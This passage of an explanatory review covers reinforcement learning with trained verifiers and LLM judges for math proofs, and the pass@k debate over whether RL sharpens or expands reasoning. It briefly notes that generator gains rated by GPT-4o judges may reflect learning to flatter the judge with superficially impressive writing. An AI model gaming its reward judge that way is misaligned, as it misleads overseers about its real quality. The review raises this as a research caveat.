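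This is the strongest evidence in the paper because mathematicians graded the proofs. Shao and colleagues also report that their model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but their own verifier graded those proofs, and of the three models, only theirs had been trained on that verifier's grades. In the competitions, the proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 analyses, and the model usually identified the real faults in the proofs that fell short. So the verifier could tell good proofs from bad ones fairly well even at this level, though the three competitions contain only 24 problems.

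### OpenAI's olympiad model and the "universal verifier"

In July 2025, four months before DeepSeek published its method, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had also solved five of the six IMO problems. The model wrote its proofs in prose and used no tools. Three former IMO medallists graded them for OpenAI and awarded 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the olympiad result, wrote that this kind of work required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. He attributed the result to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute, not to a method designed for the olympiad. He did not explain what had judged the proofs during training.

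The name "universal verifier" comes from press reports. The Information reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* (August 2025) that OpenAI had been developing a system by that name, in which one language model researches and grades another's answers during reinforcement learning. This would fit Wei's description, but OpenAI has not published such a method or confirmed that it used one to train the olympiad model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a trained judge can produce a similar result, which makes the report plausible but does not show that OpenAI used the same approach.

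### A general language model as the judge

DeepSeek's verifier specialises in proofs. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a more general method, reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model (RLLM). The reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a score, like the generative verifiers described earlier, and can work with or without a reference answer.

To train the judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they sampled 16 answers per problem from the generator they planned to improve, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer right or wrong, and the judge learned to predict these marks. It then supplied the rewards while the generator trained on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based checker could not reliably match. The table gives the generator's average score on five mathematics competitions when the judges saw no reference answers.

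| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| Best reward model that outputs only a number | 36.1% |
| The 1.7-billion-parameter model judging itself | 38.8% |
| The same model after training as a judge | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B without special training | 41.3% |
| The 32-billion-parameter model without special training | 41.9% |
| The same model after training as a judge | 43.4% |

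Giving the trained judge the reference answers made it about ten percentage points more accurate but did not help the generator, which then scored 43.2%. A rule-based checker with the same reference answers raised the generator's score only to 35.7%. A strong judge can therefore replace an answer key in training, at least when the generator is much weaker than the judge. The method still needed GPT-OSS-120B to mark the answers the judge learned from.

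### Can the verifier stay ahead of the generator?

A verifier becomes less useful as its generator catches up with it, and the two projects found different ways to keep it ahead.

In RLLM, the verifier's advantage comes mostly from size. The small model improved by a few points when it acted as its own judge, which shows that checking was somewhat easier for it than solving. But training it to judge its own answers produced no further gain. Judge training did help the larger model, provided it trained on answers from the generator it would judge. When the larger model trained on answers from a Llama model or a larger Qwen model instead, the generator ended at 41.1% and 40.4% respectively, below the 41.9% it reached with an untrained judge. These differences are small, but they fit *RL Tango*'s earlier finding that a verifier must learn from its current generator. RLLM's judge trained only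 on answers from the generator's starting version, so the experiment does not show how long the judge's advantage would last.

A developer of the strongest available model has no larger model to use as a judge. DeepSeek's method is more relevant to this case because its generator and verifier are the same size and eventually become one model. The verifier's advantage comes from extra computation, since 64 analyses can reveal faults that the generator misses in one attempt at a proof. Training the verifier on the results then makes it better at finding such faults in a single analysis.

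Automatic labeling works only for faults that the model sometimes detects. If the model has learned a false theorem, it may accept a proof that relies on that theorem in all 64 analyses, and the automatic process will label the proof correct. The next verifier would learn the same mistake. Occasional grading by mathematicians could reveal this. The good competition results suggest that it had not become a serious problem after DeepSeek's two automated rounds, but they do not show whether it would after many more.

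A proof checker avoids this problem because its rules do not depend on how capable the generator is, so an error cannot pass just because it is subtle. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which gets harder as theorems and programs grow more complicated. The typical specification in SWE-Proof already has 117 lines.

### Evidence outside mathematics and code

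There is much less evidence that a trained judge can improve work in other fields. After training on mathematics alone, the generator in RLLM improved from 15.6% to 18.8% on physics problems. This suggests that the skills carry over, but these physics problems have answers that a grader can check.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried 1,000 open-ended prompts from real conversations. The 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own responses by comparing them in pairs, since there was no right answer to predict. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. Its win rate on creative writing rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, but a conventional reward model achieved 15.8%, so the judge's written reasoning gave no clear advantage.

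OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged these wins, so the results may show that the generator learned to write what language models rate highly, which could include flattery and superficially impressive writing. DeepSeek-R1's large gain on AlpacaEval, which followed training with reward models for helpfulness, has the same weakness. In mathematics, experts could check the judge by grading the final proofs. A comparable test for essays or research would need experts not involved in the training to grade the work without knowing which model wrote it.

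## Does this training teach new reasoning or bring out what was there?

A model that scores higher after RLVR may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It may also have become more consistent on problems it already solved sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two effects by comparing the trained model's pass@k with that of its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning.

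### The two positions

One view is that training only sharpens the model, raising the probability of correct solutions that the base model already writes occasionally. In that case, pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays level or falls. The other view is that training expands what the model can do, so that it solves problems the base model fails in hundreds of attempts. In that case, pass@k rises at large k too.

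Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.01%. The average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%. But the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. This lowers the average pass@256 from 96% to 51%, so the two models' pass@k curves cross as k increases.

### What the comparison can miss

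A language model gives every token some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for it. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a problem as within reach only if a correct answer appears in a fixed number of samples. If 256 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1.2%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Training that raises the rate from 0.1% to 5% can therefore bring a problem within reach by this measure, even though the base model would have solved it with a few thousand attempts.

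When k is large, a model can also get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. An answer matcher also counts right answers reached through unsound reasoning.

Length limits can distort the comparison because evaluators normally mark an answer wrong if the model runs out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's solutions but only 12.2% of its trained version's. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at that limit, crossed at about 16,000 tokens but not by a statistically reliable margin, and crossed reliably at about 32,000.

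### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion) to versions trained by GRPO, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and problems with images. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually passed them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

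The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, gave similar curves.

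In a separate experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

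Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss came later. Five other algorithms, including PPO and DAPO, gave similar results. Sampling the trained model more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's, did not close the gap at large k. A weak KL penalty, which in theory should preserve variety, made pass@128 much worse.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, which suggests that the limit comes from reinforcement learning rather than the model's size.

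Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, because it gave them high probability. This evidence is thin, since it comes from two AIME problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model.

Yang's later analysis makes the crossing less certain. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars for each point cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, at the usual token limits. Only one crossing passed a suitable test, by a narrow margin, and it failed after a correction for testing nine models. But with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 problems that were not in the training data, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter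 models showed no reliable loss at up to 128 attempts.

### Longer and broader training

ProRL (2025), from a team mostly at NVIDIA, argued that the earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1, using a variant of GRPO that skips uninformative questions, keeps a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model. The second version ran for 3,000 updates on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. The team held that base models catch up with RL-trained models only in subjects the base models have already practised heavily.

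Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version still led the base model at the largest number of attempts they plotted, which supports the claim that training expanded what the model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%.

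Across 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, as the ProRL team would expect. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that very rarely solves a problem may solve it in one test and not in another. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

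Training also stopped helping after about 3,000 updates. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, restarted progress by sampling 512 rollouts per question instead of 16. A correct approach that the model uses 1% of the time appears in only 15% of groups of 16, but in more than 99% of groups of 512. When it doesn't appear, rewarding the other correct solutions can take probability away from it. In a simplified simulation, these losses disappeared once the groups were large enough. Yue and colleagues had seen a smaller benefit from raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32, though the base model still overtook the trained one.

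### How training loses solutions

Sharpening can affect equally hard problems differently. In an example from Yang, ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On average, training improved results on hard problems. Of the problems the base model solved, the trained model settled on one wrong answer for 2–3%, and these caused the loss at large k. It failed to recover on most of them even when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

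*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such losses. It treats training as a change in how often the model uses each of several strategies across all problems. A model that uses algebra more often has to use something else less often, so its success rate falls on problems that needed the other strategy. The paper proves that once strategies are specialised enough, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. A real model can choose its strategy by problem, so better training might avoid some of these losses.

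*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that diversity collapses because most updates go to problems the model can already solve if given many attempts. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the success rate is roughly 1/8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256 but still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 for the paper's 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two hard benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

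During this training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. A fall in average pass@256 therefore does not show that a model has learned nothing new. Updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no training signal from such problems, but here each wrong answer earned −1, which presumably pushed the model away from the mistakes it had sampled.

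### A curriculum at the edge of ability

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aimed training at problems the model almost never solves. Each of three rounds has the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, in three separate runs, to show how hard each problem is for it.
2. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, and the model learns to imitate them.
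3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include many hard ones but also enough that it sometimes solves.

The researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base versions failed a test problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and curriculum training made 226 of these solvable. Unsolved cases fell only to 350, so 38 cases that the base models could solve must have become unsolved after training.

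This is evidence that the boundary can move, but reinforcement learning did not move it alone. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and the main comparison does not include a model trained on those solutions without GRPO. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model trained to imitate R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 15.2% of MATH-500. In DeepSeek's tests, an earlier, smaller model of the same kind scored far higher. If length limits or formatting caused the low scores, part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly.

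### Joining simple skills

A model could also become able to solve long problems by getting more reliable at short ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it gets all five right 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for all five to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

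The experiments used four invented systems of calculation, such as one that adds journeys along a number line written in a cipher. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained with GRPO on single operations only, then attempted problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Multiplying the success rates on the separate steps gave a good prediction of success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Llama and Gemma also got worse at some operations they had already mastered.

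The models had never practised these chains in training, which makes this the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce new abilities. But the paper's own example shows how much this conclusion depends on k, the number of attempts. A chain that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. With a large enough k, the same improvement would look like sharpening.

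### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gain from RL by changing how a base model writes. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

The main method runs both models at every token. If the two models have the same most probable next token, the system samples from the base model. If they differ, it uses the trained model's choice. The models differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choice there recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). The next table compares this method with simpler changes, using 16 attempts per problem.

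| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Start with "Alright", then take the base model's top token where the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Take the trained model's top token where the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The trained model habitually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The choices after that opening added another 5.2 points. Using a rule to insert "Wait" made the base model worse, although the trained model writes the word about six times per solution. The rule put it after a formula and before a new heading, whether or not anything needed checking. Words such as "Wait" made up a tiny part of the borrowed text. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters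 of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

Four per cent is also a large number of replacements. The successful solutions in that sample contained about 240 visible ones each, and every replacement changes the text from which the base model continues. The mixed solutions were nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's. Still, the base model can carry out most of the reasoning once something steers it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a compatible finding, that training changed a model's output probabilities but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

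In a larger run, the mixed method also avoided much of the loss at large k.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Mixed, token by token | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

Using the trained model for 92% of whole solutions and the base model for the rest gave the same pass@1 as the mixed method but a pass@256 of only 61.5%. The mixed method's lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model falls just short. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 72.5% for the mixed method, 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base model. The gains from training can therefore be at least partly separated from the loss of variety it causes. The mixed method runs two models at once, so comparisons at the same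 number of attempts don't hold computation equal.

### Why sharpening the base model was not enough

If RLVR only sharpened the base model's distribution, sharpening it directly might work as well. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which aims to draw each solution with probability proportional to P(y|x)⁴ instead of P(y|x). On MATH-500, power sampling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the most probable token.

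Raising probabilities to a power favours solutions that are already likely under the model, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 20% of the time and one wrong solution 10% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power makes the correct solution 16 times as likely as the wrong one, instead of twice as likely. If the starting probabilities are reversed, as they often are on hard problems, the wrong solution gains the same advantage. Reinforcement learning uses an answer key, so it can favour a correct solution that the base model rarely writes, and the trained model can apply what it learned to new problems.

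The sampler accounts for some of the failure. It approximates the target by repeatedly rewriting parts of a solution, and on AIME it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. A better sampler or a higher length limit might recover more of the gain.

### From small models to frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained for at most a few thousand updates, mostly on mathematics. R1-Zero was much larger and received more updates, and the leading systems of 2026 have probably had far more training. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on those systems because their developers do not release the base models.

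The effect of model size is unclear. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's second version had a net loss of 127 questions, but two 14-billion-parameter models had net losses of only 15 and 7. Larger base models also solve more of the questions to begin with, which leaves less room for gains. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that the advantage of RLVR over ordinary fine-tuning narrowed at 32 billion parameters, where it looked more like efficient sampling than new ability. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at pass@64.

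More computation could widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on how developers use it. Training for longer on the same problems lowered pass@256 in two of these studies. Larger groups of rollouts, new kinds of task and outside solutions to the hardest problems all helped in others. Developers of frontier systems have the resources for all three, but they haven't published enough detail to show how they balance them.

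The length of the task probably matters more than the size of the model. The experiments use problems short enough for a base model to solve by luck in a few hundred attempts. If an agent's task has 1,000 steps and every step must succeed, the chance of completing it is about one in 17 trillion at 97% reliability per step, and 37% at 99.9%. Training that only made familiar steps more reliable would then give the model an ability that no practical amount of sampling could have drawn from its base model. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the true figures are less extreme, but the same reasoning applies to the long proofs of open problems that models now produce. Those proofs show that the finished systems can reach results nobody had written down, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, because nobody outside the laboratories knows what the base models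 could do with the same number of attempts.
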